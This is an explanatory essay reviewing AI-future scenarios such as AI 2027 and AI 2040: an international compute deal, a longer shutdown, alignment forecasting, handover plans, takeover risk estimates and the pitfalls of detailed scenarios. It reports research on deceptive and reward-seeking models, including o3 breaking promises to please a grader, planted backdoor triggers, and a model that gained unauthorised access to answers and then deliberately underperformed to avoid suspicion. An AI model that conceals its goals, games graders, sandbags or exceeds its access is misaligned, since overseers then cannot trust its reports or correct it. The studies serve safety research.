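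China may also see no need for a deal. The prediction that it will agree is based on the view that it is falling behind, but the critique puts the American lead in AI models at only about eight months and doubts that it will grow. China already produces more batteries, industrial robots, electricity and much else than the United States. To accept such intrusive inspections, its leaders would have to believe both that they were losing and that a gap of a few months could be fatal.

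The author who replied concedes that the argument for China's cooperation becomes much weaker if China catches up or does not see the gap as dangerous. But the US would then have more reason to want a deal, because the side that is behind gains more from one. Both sides have to want a deal at the same time, so the best chance may come when neither is sure who is ahead.

The critique's third concern is surveillance. Monitoring equipment could let governments read nearly everything people ask AI systems, including when they use AI for business, engineering and political campaigns. The plan does allow some private use, in which the company running the AI keeps no record of what users ask. It reserves computing power equivalent to up to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips worldwide for fully private use. The equivalent of another 100 million chips would offer partial privacy, and up to 100 billion would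 offer none.

The author replies that surveillance would be worse under every alternative except a complete halt, because fewer companies and countries would control advanced AI and the public would know less about it. The author also says the plan would still work reasonably well if it allowed far more private use and dropped the ban on open weights. This is a large concession, and a future version of the plan should probably include more of these changes. Privacy protections would still be difficult to enforce, because each government has a strong interest in checking that its rival trains no dangerous AI but little interest in checking that its rival respects the privacy of the rival's own citizens.

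### The dry tinder problem

Davidson is sympathetic to Plan A but worries about what happens if it fails. He compares the plan to stopping a fire at the gates of a city and then building large wooden structures to study the flames. Under Plan A, AI software stays close to the point of an intelligence explosion while companies keep adding chips, so the world's compute grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040.

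By the paper's rule, each tenfold increase makes an explosion about five times faster. If the deal collapsed in 2033, after two tenfold increases, the explosion would be about 25 (5²) times as fast as one without the deal. If it collapsed in 2040, after four, the explosion would be about 600 (5⁴) times as fast. An explosion that would have taken a year would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. Forbidden algorithms add to the danger because they are public, so anyone who breaks the deal can start using them at once.

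This also makes the agreement less stable. A country that could build superintelligence in a week has more to gain from cheating, and a country that suspects its rival of cheating has a reason to move first.

The proposal relies mainly on mutual destruction of compute, since nobody can race with destroyed chips. Davidson doubts that governments would detect a violation and act on it within days. A cheating country could copy its model and algorithms elsewhere before its data centres were destroyed, then rebuild with a head start.

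He doubts even more that they would choose to act. Fear of retaliation, which stops the first strike in nuclear deterrence, might in Plan A stop China from punishing an American violation, because the US would destroy China's data centres in return. China would also end up weaker relative to the US. In the scenario's 2040, it has more than half as much compute as the US, but both countries' spare chips are stored in their old proportions, so if only those chips survived, China would have a tenth as much. To stop either side from quickly rebuilding, the two countries would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then make up most of the physical economy.

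Davidson mentions a possible fix: letting highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres without human approval when they detect a violation. That would make the threat more believable, but it would also give AI one of the most dangerous decisions in the world, possibly years before the handover that the deal is meant to prepare for.

Bayesian Investor replies that the danger may depend less on speed than on how much people know about aligning AI when the explosion starts, and the deal gives researchers time to learn. People and AI systems also wouldn't have to go as fast as the hardware allowed. Davidson accepts part of this. If someone thinks the default path almost certainly ends in extinction, a faster explosion adds little risk. It adds risk mainly if they think a shortage of compute would otherwise have prevented an explosion altogether.

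An early collapse could leave the world with much of the added danger and little of the added knowledge. By 2033, researchers would have had only about four extra years, but compute would already have grown a hundredfold. The author estimates a 35 to 40 percent chance of collapse in the first five years, which accounts for most of the political risk.

### Limiting compute instead

Davidson leans towards the reverse: governments would ban new data centres and chip factories but let capability rise slowly through better software. If the agreement collapsed, there would then be far fewer chips to race with. Larsen, who co-wrote the plan, agrees that limiting capability mainly by restricting compute would be easier to enforce.

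The main drawback is that the software might be harder to trust. Companies with less compute may turn to smaller, more efficient models that reason in internal codes no human can read, instead of large models that reason in ordinary language. Better software is also easier for a covert project to steal than better hardware, although developers could favour algorithms that work well only on very large or specialised machines.

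Davidson does not claim to know which arrangement is safer, but he argues for limiting compute first because that is easier to reverse. If software turns out to be too risky, governments can allow more data centres later, whereas it will be very hard to persuade anyone to tear down existing ones. Given so much uncertainty, this is a good argument, provided governments can keep new algorithms away from covert projects.

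### A longer halt

The scenario also describes four other strategies, which Zvi Mowshowitz summarises. These include Plan B, in which the US sabotages its rivals to gain time, Plan C, in which it uses its lead to work on safety, and Plan D, in which it races. The AI Futures Project does not expect the winner of a race to have much of a lead. If it is right, Plan C would leave little time for safety work.

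Plan S, for "shut it all down", is the closest rival to Plan A. It would halt nearly all AI progress for an unspecified time. The authors have some sympathy for it but think it would be unstable and hard to win support for. At a 5 percent yearly risk of collapse, a thirty-year halt would have only a 21 percent chance of lasting, and even at 2 percent the chance would be 55 percent. Bayesian Investor adds that people would benefit much less from it, because it would bring no fast growth or large dividend to keep voters supportive.

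Enforcement could be difficult too. The scenario suggests that a taboo like the one on human cloning could make AI research at least ten times slower. Bayesian Investor thinks this would take extensive surveillance, because the line between forbidden AI research and ordinary computer science is much less clear than the line around cloning.

A large practical advantage of Plan S is that its rule, "train nothing more capable", is far simpler than a ceiling that officials keep raising. Under Plan A, regulators must repeatedly decide whether the next model is safe, while companies and voters press them to say yes. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who favours Plan S, doubts that they would decide well. According to Mowshowitz, Soares expects people who work on alignment with AI's help to settle on wrong answers. But he also thinks an attempt at Plan A could produce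 evidence alarming enough to make leaders switch to Plan S.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI (2025) have drafted a treaty along those lines. A coalition led by the US and China would limit the scale of AI training and restrict dangerous research. People could keep using today's safe AI applications, and the halt would last until development could continue without catastrophic risk. The treaty sets no date for this, so it might have to last much longer than eleven years.

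The draft, however, requires less access than Plan A. *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* notes that governments could enforce such a halt with declarations of compute and physical inspections, without seeing anyone's algorithms, and compares the MIRI proposal to the scenario's own six-month stop in 2029. The two plans could therefore start in much the same way, with governments counting chips and pausing large-scale research before they agreed on when, or whether, to resume.

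## How do scenarios treat the alignment of advanced AI?

A deal to slow AI gives researchers more time, but they still have to solve alignment before that time runs out. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and his co-authors had to pick one set of goals for their fictional AI, and one of them later recalled giving that choice only a 10 or 20 percent chance. In *AI 2040*, AI systems about as capable as the best human experts do most of the alignment research during a long pause. Ryan Greenblatt, a co-author of *AI 2040*, has put the risk of an AI takeover at 7 to 75 percent, depending on how hard people try to prevent it.

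### Why alignment is so hard to forecast

Forecasters can at least extend the trend in compute to 2036, because they will still be measuring the same thing. They can't do the same for alignment, because today's tests measure how a model behaves while people can still correct it. A scenario writer needs to know how a far more capable system, perhaps built in another way, would behave once nobody could correct it.

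Small differences in training can also have large effects. Qureshi's summary of an interview with the AI researcher Owain Evans describes a model trained on a mixture of normal recipes and harmful seafood recipes. The model usually behaved normally but became misaligned whenever a prompt mentioned the sea, even in an unrelated context. In another experiment, a model taught to prefer owls wrote sequences of apparently meaningless numbers, and a second model trained on those numbers came to prefer owls too. The researchers planted both traits deliberately, so the results don't show how often this happens by accident. But developers can miss a trigger they don't know to look for, and someone writing a scenario about 2035 knows far less about the training data than developers will at that time.

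Alignment failures may also stay hidden. In the interview published by Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo argued that a capable misaligned AI might realise that its goals differ from its developers' and conceal this until it no longer had to. Passing a test would then be weak evidence of alignment. For example, a tester might think an AI is equally likely to be aligned or deceptive, and expect an aligned AI to pass every time and a deceptive one 90 percent of the time. A pass would raise the tester's estimate that the AI is aligned from 50 to only about 53 percent. Repeating the test adds little evidence if a deceptive AI recognises it each time. A scenario can therefore describe an AI that behaves well for ten years before a catastrophe without inconsistency.

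### How *AI 2027* chose its AI's goals

*AI Goals Forecast* (Kokotajlo, 2025), a supplement to *AI 2027*, sets out six kinds of goal that Agent-3, the scenario's automated research engineer, might have. Its developers have written a specification of how it should behave, but they put about 95 percent of their research effort and experiment compute into making it more capable. Almost all grading during its training is automatic, and other AI systems judge the tasks that have no clearly checkable answer.

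Kokotajlo and two co-authors, Thomas Larsen and Eli Lifland, each estimated how likely each kind of goal was to feature prominently in Agent-3's behaviour. Several kinds can be prominent at once, so the columns add up to more than 100 percent.

| Possible goal | Example | Kokotajlo | Larsen | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The written specification | It follows the text even where its developers meant something else | 25% | 5% | 40% |
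| The developers' intentions | It does what they meant even where the text differs | 15% | 30% | 40% |
| A distorted version of either | It adopts a conveniently loose idea of honesty | 70% | 40% | 50% |
| Reinforcement | It tries to get high scores from its grader | 50% | 5% | 20% |
| Proxies | It values something that tended to go with high scores, such as gaining resources | 50% | 80% | 50% |
| Something else | It copies an AI from science fiction, or reasons its way to its own morality | 50% | 90% | 50% |

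All three also thought it 80 or 90 percent likely that Agent-3 would have different goals in different situations. For example, it might usually pursue high scores but obey the specification whenever the text was completely unambiguous.

The main argument for expecting reinforcement to become an AI's goal is that an AI with any other goal will sometimes score lower than it could have, and training will then push it towards caring about the score. Kokotajlo gives several replies, including that conflicts between the AI's goal and its score might be too rare in training to matter, and that most people don't live for their brain's reward signals, although those signals shape what they learn.

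An experiment with a small neural network shows how an AI might learn a proxy for the intended goal. The network learned to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always near the top right. When researchers moved the cheese, the network went past it to the top right corner. "Get the cheese" and "go to the top right" earned the same score in training, so the score could not determine which goal the network learned. Researchers can't yet reliably predict which of two such goals an AI will find easier to learn.

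In *AI 2027*, Agent-3 ends up with a heavily distorted version of its specification. Its successor, Agent-4, is distorted further and comes to value things like knowledge and power for their own sake, though they are normally useful only for reaching other goals. Both systems pretend to follow the specification. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said the team tried to choose the most likely answer to broad questions, such as whether the AI would be misaligned. The AI's exact goal was much harder to predict, so they forced themselves to pick one. Lifland recalled the figure of 10 or 20 percent.

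The low figure matters less than it may seem, because much of the plot would still work if the AI had a different goal. An AI that wanted high scores might deceive its developers as readily as one that wanted power. But the plot would not work if the AI did what its developers intended, and Lifland thought there was a 40 percent chance that doing so would be a prominent goal of Agent-3. The finished story doesn't show how much its co-authors disagreed.

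### What the 2026 experiments suggest

Scenarios written now have to start from systems that researchers can test, and some of the newest evidence supports the reinforcement hypothesis, which the story did not use. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studies *reinforcement learning*, in which a grader scores a model's attempts and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. As long as the grader rewards the right behaviour, a model that seeks high scores acts just like one that shares its developers' goals.

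To tell the two apart, researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI gave copies of the same model opposite beliefs by training them on invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing tasks and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. In the other's, the preferences were reversed. The researchers then gave both copies a task they could complete only by breaking a promise.

| Version of OpenAI's o3 | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
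|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. Across 14 coding tests, later versions also sided more with the grader against users and developers, but their choices between other parties changed comparatively little. So training seems to have made the model more sensitive to the grader rather than more suggestible in general.

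These versions of o3 had no safety training, unlike the model OpenAI released, and AI companies have built much more capable models since. The result may still apply in the 2030s because developers keep increasing reinforcement learning, and a skilled reward-seeker can score as well as an aligned model, in which case training would not correct it. The experiment doesn't show what such a system would do when its actions are no longer graded. Still, the result is a good reason to give reinforcement more than the 5 percent Larsen gave it in 2025.

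Van der Weij and colleagues, in *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 2026), offer a mathematical account of why traits spread in training. They predict that, for a given amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work everywhere, such as seeking reward. A toy calculation shows the idea. Suppose each round of training doubles the strength of whatever earned the reward, and that reward-seeking starts out a million times weaker than the habits suited to each kind of task:

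- If 24 rounds cover two kinds of task, each habit doubles 12 times and reaches 4,096 times its starting strength. Reward-seeking works on both kinds, so it doubles 24 times, but it only reaches about 17 on the same scale.
- If the 24 rounds cover twelve kinds of task, each habit doubles twice and reaches 4. Reward-seeking again reaches 17, so it is now the stronger.

*Physics of RL* describes a toy model with a similar result, in which reward-seeking that starts out very rare can still become dominant if training is varied enough. This reasoning applies to any system that learns from rewards, so it is relevant further into the future than a test of o3. But scenario writers can't use it to derive a date or a probability, since nobody knows how strong such tendencies are in a real model when training starts.

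Developers may be able to change those starting strengths. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* examines how a model's state before heavy reinforcement learning affects the result. If good habits start out strong enough, training might reinforce them instead. In real models, OpenAI found that reinforcement learning aimed at beneficial traits improved behaviour on dozens of benchmarks, including in areas the training had not covered, and that the gains held up under adversarial pressure. This makes misalignment look less inevitable. However, a model whose goal was to please its graders would also do well on many of these benchmarks, so the result is weaker evidence about the model's goals than about its behaviour.

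Reading a model's written reasoning might settle some of these doubts, and is sometimes very revealing. Højmark and colleagues cite a case from Anthropic's documentation for Mythos, in which a model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers and then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". But a model can also act on its beliefs about the grader without writing them down. In tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, two versions of o3 reasoned about the grader in 30 to 32 percent of transcripts but acted to please it in 39 to 42 percent, so they sometimes acted to please it without writing any reasoning about it.

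Researchers in the 2030s will have this kind of evidence only if AI systems still reason in words. In *AI 2027*, Agent-3 passes itself long lists of numbers that no human can read. In *AI 2040*, according to Astral Codex Ten, companies keep their systems' reasoning readable because they no longer have to race. *AI 2040* also assumes that monitoring this reasoning works, which the o3 results make less certain.

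### From human-level AI to handover in *AI 2040*

Once *AI 2040*'s governments have paused at expert-level AI in the mid-2030s, trust in AI grows in stages, according to Astral Codex Ten:

1. Companies use roughly today's alignment techniques. These might still mostly work, because the systems are fairly close to current ones.
2. Researchers get whatever useful work they can from these systems, and use it to build AI that does alignment research honestly instead of faking it.
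3. That AI then does tens of billions of researcher-years of work on alignment. In the best case, it produces a more mathematical kind of AI that people can prove to be aligned, or at least willing to accept correction.
4. People meanwhile debate which values AI should have and how far it should obey governments.
5. Around 2040, once people are very certain that the systems are aligned, governments give them the final say over a few decisions, such as whether to launch nuclear weapons.
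6. Superintelligence waits for a stricter standard of proof, because a method that works on expert-level AI could fail on something far more capable.

Scott Alexander argues for the handover on the grounds that most of the remaining dangers would come from people. A government could break the agreement or start a nuclear war, and an aligned AI with control of the weapons could refuse. This argument depends on the evidence that the AI is aligned. If that evidence is wrong, the handover gives a misaligned AI the powers that people most wanted to protect.

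Rodriguez and Cox note that the pause can continue indefinitely if alignment remains unsolved, although the agreement may not last. Kokotajlo doubts that human researchers alone could solve alignment in a decade. He expects developers to change how they build AI several times on the way to superintelligence, and some of those changes could force researchers to start over. But he finds it plausible that a billion aligned AI researchers, each thinking 100 times as fast as a human, could solve the problem in a few years.

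A billion such AI researchers would complete 100 billion researcher-years every year. Human researchers would still have to understand the results, and would think no faster than they do now. The useful speed of alignment research may therefore depend much more on how easily people can check a result than on how many AI systems do the research.

Greenblatt and Larsen cover the technical steps in a roadmap that they call a very rough draft. They wrote it mainly for AI 2040's Plan C, in which a responsible company leads its rivals by one to 12 months. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* divides it into four phases:

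- **Preparation** lasts until AI makes the labour of AI research about three times as productive.
- **Mitigation** begins when AI becomes very useful for safety work but also capable enough to cause serious harm by scheming.
- **A pause** begins when AI could, if aligned, take over both AI research and safety research. The company spends most of its lead here.
- **After the handover**, AI systems build their own successors and decide on strategy.

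Pausing later gives researchers better AI help, but it also means handling more dangerous systems before the pause. Greenblatt and Larsen discuss pausing earlier, at the point where people might be unable to control anything more capable. But they think the overall risk under Plan C is probably lowest if the company accepts some danger of losing control before the pause, because that leaves more time to make the handover safe. They also consider an AI takeover arguably the most likely outcome of Plan C, because it gives researchers only months, compared with years under Plan A.

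Before the company hands over to AI, it needs systems that are aligned, wise and competent enough to make their successors more so. Preserving alignment most of the time would not be enough. If each generation had a 98 percent chance of passing its alignment on to the next, alignment would have only about an 82 percent chance of surviving ten generations. The first systems therefore have to be able to notice and correct their own mistakes, and testers can't fully confirm this in advance.

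### Can possibly misaligned AI help to solve alignment?

Using one AI to help align the next seems circular. If people can't tell whether an AI is aligned, they can't trust its advice on how to align its successor. A misaligned system could recommend a subtly flawed method so that its successor shared its goals.

Alexander calls this a bootstraps problem and gives two answers. The first is that AI may become misaligned gradually as it grows more capable, so expert-level systems might still be safe enough to do useful work. The plan relies mainly on the second, which is to contain and monitor the systems closely enough that people can use them without trusting them.

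The second answer deals with escape much better than with bad research. People can check some results, for example by repeating an experiment or testing a new monitoring tool on a model they deliberately made deceptive. It is much harder to check an argument that a method will still work on AI far more capable than any that exists. The problem is worse because, as the o3 experiment showed, an AI can mislead its users without a secret plan. If it wants approval, it will write alignment research that looks right to whoever grades it. The circle can be broken if most of the important work is easy to check, but it is unclear how much of it is.

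These systems might also not be good enough at philosophy. The plan raises some questions that no test could settle, including what people should value and when an AI should overrule a government. For instance, the scenario's rules for space settlements forbid torture but leave superintelligence to work out what counts as torture.

One Plan A author accepts that this much philosophical skill may be hard to produce and may not appear by default, and wishes the team had thought and written about it more carefully. The author replies that under Plan A many people would have access to human-level AI for many years and would, hopefully, make progress. This seems a reasonable case for a long pause, but more time and more researchers may not be enough, since philosophers have worked on some of these questions for over two thousand years without agreeing.

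The doubt matters less if people at first hand over only narrow tasks to AI. An AI can refuse to launch nuclear weapons without a complete theory of ethics, but it would need something closer to one to design a civilisation. A commenter on *The Checklist*, a post about making AI safe, agrees that AI would have to be philosophically competent and make a real effort on questions whose answers are almost impossible to check, but expects ruling out serious misalignment to be the hardest part in practice.

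### Should people plan a handover at all?

By late 2026, planning for a handover had become controversial among AI researchers. In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that Apollo Research has warned of the risks and that the alignment researcher Jan Leike has rejected the suggestion that AI developers silently agree on it. The researcher Boaz Barak wants people to stay in control by using well-behaved AI to monitor other AI and keep misaligned systems too weak to endanger the world. According to Mowshowitz, this would require capping the speed of progress, and Barak does not know a good way to do that.

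Mowshowitz dislikes the idea of a handover but thinks the alternatives proposed so far are either worse or too unstable to last. The only other plan he considers no worse is not building superintelligence. His view strongly challenges scenarios in which people keep control of superintelligence indefinitely, because their writers need to explain how slow human decisions remain effective.

A handover could also happen without anyone choosing it. Greenblatt and Larsen expect companies to keep people nominally in charge for too long while raising AI's capability too quickly. People would then lose control because they could no longer follow what was happening. A company that planned for the handover could at least measure how close the handover was and refuse to go further.

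### How likely is a catastrophe?

Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, estimates the risk separately for different levels of effort. He arranges five plans by how much political will they need and how much time this would secure for safety work:

| Greenblatt's plan | Who makes the effort | Time or resources for safety |
|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, through strong international cooperation | About 10 years |
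| B | The US government | 1 to 3 years |
| C | The leading AI company | 2 to 9 months |
| D | A small team inside a company | A limited amount of compute |
| E | Almost nobody | Almost none |

He puts the risk of an AI takeover at 7 percent under Plan A and 75 percent under Plan E. His plan letters don't fully match those in *AI 2040*.

If these figures are roughly right, the greatest uncertainty is how people will respond. Moving 10 percentage points of probability from Plan E to Plan A would lower the overall risk by 6.8 points. Greenblatt still recommends that most effort go into Plans C and D, which need less political will. The estimates are hard to test because the world will follow only one of these plans.

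Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe under Plan A at roughly 15 percent, about twice Greenblatt's estimate, although the two numbers may not cover the same outcomes. His estimate is also higher than the LEAP panel's median for an AI-caused catastrophe by 2100, even assuming rapid progress. He compares the plan to playing Russian roulette with everyone, a one-in-six risk, but recommends it because he thinks every alternative is worse. He thinks AI would probably turn on people under current conditions, and overall, he expects that researchers will not solve alignment in time.

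Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, approach the risk from the opposite direction. These three philosophers ask how humanity might survive and identify four main ways:

| Survival story | What protects humanity | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | Scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful | Progress has been fast, and AI attracts a great deal of talent and money |
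| Cultural plateau | The world bans the research | Every country and company has a reason to continue |
| Alignment | Powerful AI has goals that keep it from destroying humanity | AI and people may compete for resources, and people will try to control AI |
| Oversight | People reliably detect and disable dangerous AI | More powerful AI needs more reliable safeguards |

Humanity survives if any one of the four works. To estimate the risk, Cappelen and colleagues take them in order and ask how likely each is to fail if the earlier ones have already failed:

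P(destruction) = f₁ × f₂ × f₃ × f₄

If each of the four protections has a 50 percent chance of failing after the earlier ones have failed, the risk that all four fail is about 6 percent. If each has an 80 percent chance of failing, the risk is 41 percent. Putting the risk below 1 percent requires giving each protection, on average, at least a 68 percent chance of working after all the earlier ones have failed. Cappelen and colleagues argue that ruling out any significant risk requires unreasonable confidence in these protections.

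The chance that each protection fails depends heavily on whether earlier ones have failed. For example, if alignment fails because AI has learned to hide its goals, dangerous systems will also be harder to detect. Multiplying four separate guesses as if the failures were unrelated would therefore underestimate the risk.

Greenblatt's method is more useful for deciding how much effort to make, while the survival stories make it easier to see where an optimist and a pessimist disagree. The definition of survival also matters. Cappelen and colleagues consider the next few thousand years, and they say humanity has failed to survive if people can no longer make meaningful choices, but not if AI holds political power and people remain free in their personal lives. By that standard, humanity would still have survived if the handover in *AI 2040* went further than planned, as it could.

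Their framework also shows how much Plan A depends on alignment. A cultural plateau has to last for thousands of years to save humanity by itself, whereas Plan A's pause is meant to last only until researchers solve alignment. According to Plan A, containment probably wouldn't work on superintelligence either. Someone who doubts that researchers can solve alignment therefore has a reason to prefer a much longer halt, even if it would be harder to maintain.

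## Does more detail make a scenario less likely to be right?

Each detail an author adds makes a scenario less likely to come true in full. A year-by-year account of the 2030s will almost certainly be wrong somewhere. But the ending is often what matters, and it can be likely even if each route to it is unlikely. Detail can also expose problems that would be easy to miss in a vaguer plan.

### Why detailed stories sound likely

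Two events cannot both happen more often than either one happens. This is the *conjunction rule*:

P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

Every future that contains both A and B also contains A, so the rule holds whether or not the two events are related.

Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, tested whether professional forecasters follow the rule that two events together can't be more probable than either one alone. In July 1982 they questioned 115 people, most of them professional analysts, at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two superpowers would suspend relations. The average estimate (a geometric mean) was 0.14 percent for the suspension alone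 and 0.47 percent for the invasion and suspension together, so the more detailed scenario was judged more than three times as likely.

Students made the same mistake about a flood that would drown more than 1,000 people. They gave it a 2.2 percent chance of happening somewhere in North America, but a 3.1 percent chance of happening because of an earthquake in California.

Tversky and Kahneman think a plausible causal link between events misleads people. If Soviet troops had entered Poland, a break in relations would have been fairly likely, and that likelihood raises people's estimate for the whole sequence. In another test, they asked students whether a randomly chosen man was more likely to have had a heart attack, or to have had one and be over 55. Fifty-eight percent wrongly chose the second answer. When the age belonged to a different, unrelated man, only 29 percent made the mistake.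 AI scenarios are especially likely to mislead in this way, because a good scenario gives every event a cause.

The Istanbul result can be read more charitably, because each forecaster saw only one version. The mention of Poland may have reminded one group of a real danger that the other had overlooked. If so, the detail corrected an estimate that was too low. Tversky and Kahneman accept that scenarios can stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome is feasible, but they object to using them as the main way to estimate probabilities. People can also avoid the mistake. Lee, Grothe and Steyvers found that prediction markets, where people trade on the chances of events, are mostly consistent with the conjunction rule.

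### Multiplying the steps

If a scenario needs ten independent steps and each has a 90 percent chance, the chance that all ten happen is

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35%

With 80 percent for each step, it falls to 11 percent.

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) lists the steps that transformative AGI would require and multiplies their probabilities, which gives a result below 1 percent. It sets a high bar, roughly AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less. A forecast can be this low without being very pessimistic about any single step, since multiplying ten steps at 63 percent each gives about 1 percent.

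A long chain of stages can also make a likely event look almost impossible. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* gives the example of Nate Silver, who in August 2015 listed six stages Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave Trump at best a 50 percent chance at each stage, or about 2 percent overall. By late March Trump had passed four stages, and prediction markets put his chance of winning at 75 percent. With two stages left, Silver's figures would have implied 25 percent.

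A candidate who has passed four stages is probably stronger than the forecaster thought, and so more likely to pass the fifth. *Multiple stage fallacy* allows that a low estimate may have been reasonable in August. The mistake was to keep 50 percent for the last stages even in a world where Trump had passed the others. The correct calculation uses conditional probabilities:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B, given A) × P(C, given A and B)

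Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated each step on the assumption that the earlier ones had succeeded, so they avoided the simplest form of the mistake. A second essay with almost the same title, *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, argues that even people who know to do this find it hard to change their estimates enough when they only imagine the earlier successes. For instance, if AI had automated all coding by 2030, a forecaster would also have learned that companies had found enough chips and that no government had stopped them, and both facts would make the next step more likely.

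How the steps are related can matter more than the probability of each one. Ten steps that each have a 90 percent chance have a 35 percent chance of all happening if they are independent. But if they all depend on the same thing, such as whether AI progress stays fast, they could succeed or fail together, and the chance would be 90 percent. If exactly one of the ten always fails, and each is equally likely to be the one that fails, the chance is zero.

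### Several routes to one ending

Multiplying the probabilities of a story's steps also understates the chance of its ending if there are other ways to reach it. Suppose a scenario has AI doing nearly all AI research by 2035, with an American company getting there first by scaling up today's methods. A forecaster gives today's methods a 40 percent chance of being enough and, if they are, gives an American company a 75 percent chance of being first. If today's methods fail, the forecaster gives a new method a 30 percent chance of succeeding in time. These estimates imply a 58 percent chance of reaching the ending, but only a 30 percent chance of reaching it the way the story describes.

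| Route | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Today's methods, American company first (the story) | 0.40 × 0.75 | 30% |
| Today's methods, another company first | 0.40 × 0.25 | 10% |
| A new method | 0.60 × 0.30 | 18% |
| The ending, by any route | Sum | 58% |

A scenario's ending can be more likely than the story that leads to it, because other routes can reach the same ending. Specifying that the company is American lowered the story's probability from 40 to 30 percent, but the ending's probability stayed at 58 percent. To cast doubt on the ending, a critic has to question something every route needs, such as a large supply of chips.

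Counting routes carelessly leads to the opposite error, as *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* warns. Ten independent routes with a 10 percent chance each give a 65 percent chance that at least one succeeds. But if all ten depend on the same breakthrough, that chance could be as low as 10 percent. Someone who lists ten ways for AI to cause a catastrophe therefore has to show that they are reasonably independent.

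Leaving out unlikely events can also make a scenario's dates too early. MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027* predicts that the scenario will look too fast in hindsight, because some unlikely event it left out will have happened. For example, 20 independent events, such as a war or a factory fire, might each have a 5 percent chance of happening and delaying AI by a year. A writer who always chooses the likelier outcome would include none of them, yet there would be a 64 percent chance of at least one happening.

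The multiplication problem affects plans more than predictions, because a plan needs particular things to go right. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the AI safety researcher Marius Hobbhahn, whose first reaction to *AI 2040* was that "too many low probability things have to go right". Mowshowitz replies, correctly, that every real future contains unlikely events. Most unlikely events would not help the plan, though. Tversky and Kahneman warn that people who judge by scenarios tend to overestimate the chance that a plan made of likely steps will succeed, and to underestimate the chance that it will fail in one of many individually unlikely ways.

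How much this counts against the plan depends on whether it can still work if some steps fail. Ryan Greenblatt, one of its authors, says it would still be fairly useful if governments carried it out only partly or badly. If so, several steps are optional, and their probabilities should not be multiplied in. The authors' estimate of 5 to 20 percent for something like Plan A already allows for many ways to fail.

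### What writing out a plan can reveal

The AI Futures Project defends detailed scenarios as a way to test proposals, a method it calls scenario scrutiny. *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* asks anyone with a proposal to write a plausible story in which the proposal makes the world better. At each step, the writer asks what happens next and whether every government and company has acted in its own best interests. If no plausible story solves the hard problems, the proposal is probably weak, but a plausible story is not enough to make a proposal good.

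The group's best example comes from its own work on *AI 2040*. The group wanted the US and China in the story to agree to a pause before either had a superhuman coder. While writing this out, it noticed that a robust agreement would need ways for each country to check on the other, and that much of the necessary technology did not exist. So it added an emergency programme earlier in the story to develop that technology, and changed which policies it recommends for the present.

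Someone who simply called for "a verified international pause" could easily have overlooked when the equipment must be ready, because the phrase includes no dates. Someone using a good checklist might have noticed the timing too, but a dated story makes it hard to overlook. This benefit doesn't depend on the story coming true, because any verified pause would need working equipment, whether it began in 2029 or 2033.

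A reader commenting on the post objects to the test of interests, citing tariffs and inconsistent export controls as signs that leaders often act on ego or whim. A writer who assumes that governments calculate their interests well could therefore predict problems that would not arise and miss others that would.

The AI Futures Project acknowledges further drawbacks. A story gives the same weight to its firmest claims and its wildest guesses, because stating probabilities ("with 38 percent probability, the government takes over") would make it awkward to read. Writers can also become more confident while still confused about the parts they skipped. The group thinks the largest risk is relying too much on one story, because even a best guess may be unlikely. Brookings' *Rise of the futurists* (2020) likewise warns that planners who work from a single scenario are more likely to cling to their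 first estimate.

### Forecasts and hopes in the same story

A prescriptive scenario has another problem, which the AI researcher Richard Ngo calls selective optimism. Ngo critiqued drafts of *AI 2040* and then published his remaining objections. According to Mowshowitz, Ngo objects that readers cannot easily tell which parts of the story people should aim for and which are there for realism. The authors might have chosen 2040 for the handover because they want that date, because they consider it the best achievable, or because it suits the story. Mowshowitz says they would prefer a slower handover, which few people would guess from the title.

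The AI Futures Project answers that only the plan's adoption, which relies on America making good choices, is a recommendation, and that the rest is prediction. Co-author Thomas Larsen also responded to Ngo by pointing to a supplement that separates the aspirational parts from the realistic ones.

This distinction works for simple cases. The American president's offer of a deal is a hope, and Chinese attempts to cheat are a prediction. It is harder to apply to the Consortium, the group of governments that runs the deal. In the story, the Consortium pauses AI development at the right time and keeps publicly released AI bad at AI research. The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* asks whether such wise decisions are a forecast or a hope. American good sense cannot fully explain these decisions, because other governments have to agree to them.

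A similar question arises about American voters. Astral Codex Ten asks where they would find the political will for such large reforms. It explains that the scenario relies on AI forecasting tools that show which policies will work, and that voters, politicians and journalists come to trust these tools. The tools may be a reasonable technical prediction, but the assumption that voters would follow their advice looks much more like a hope.

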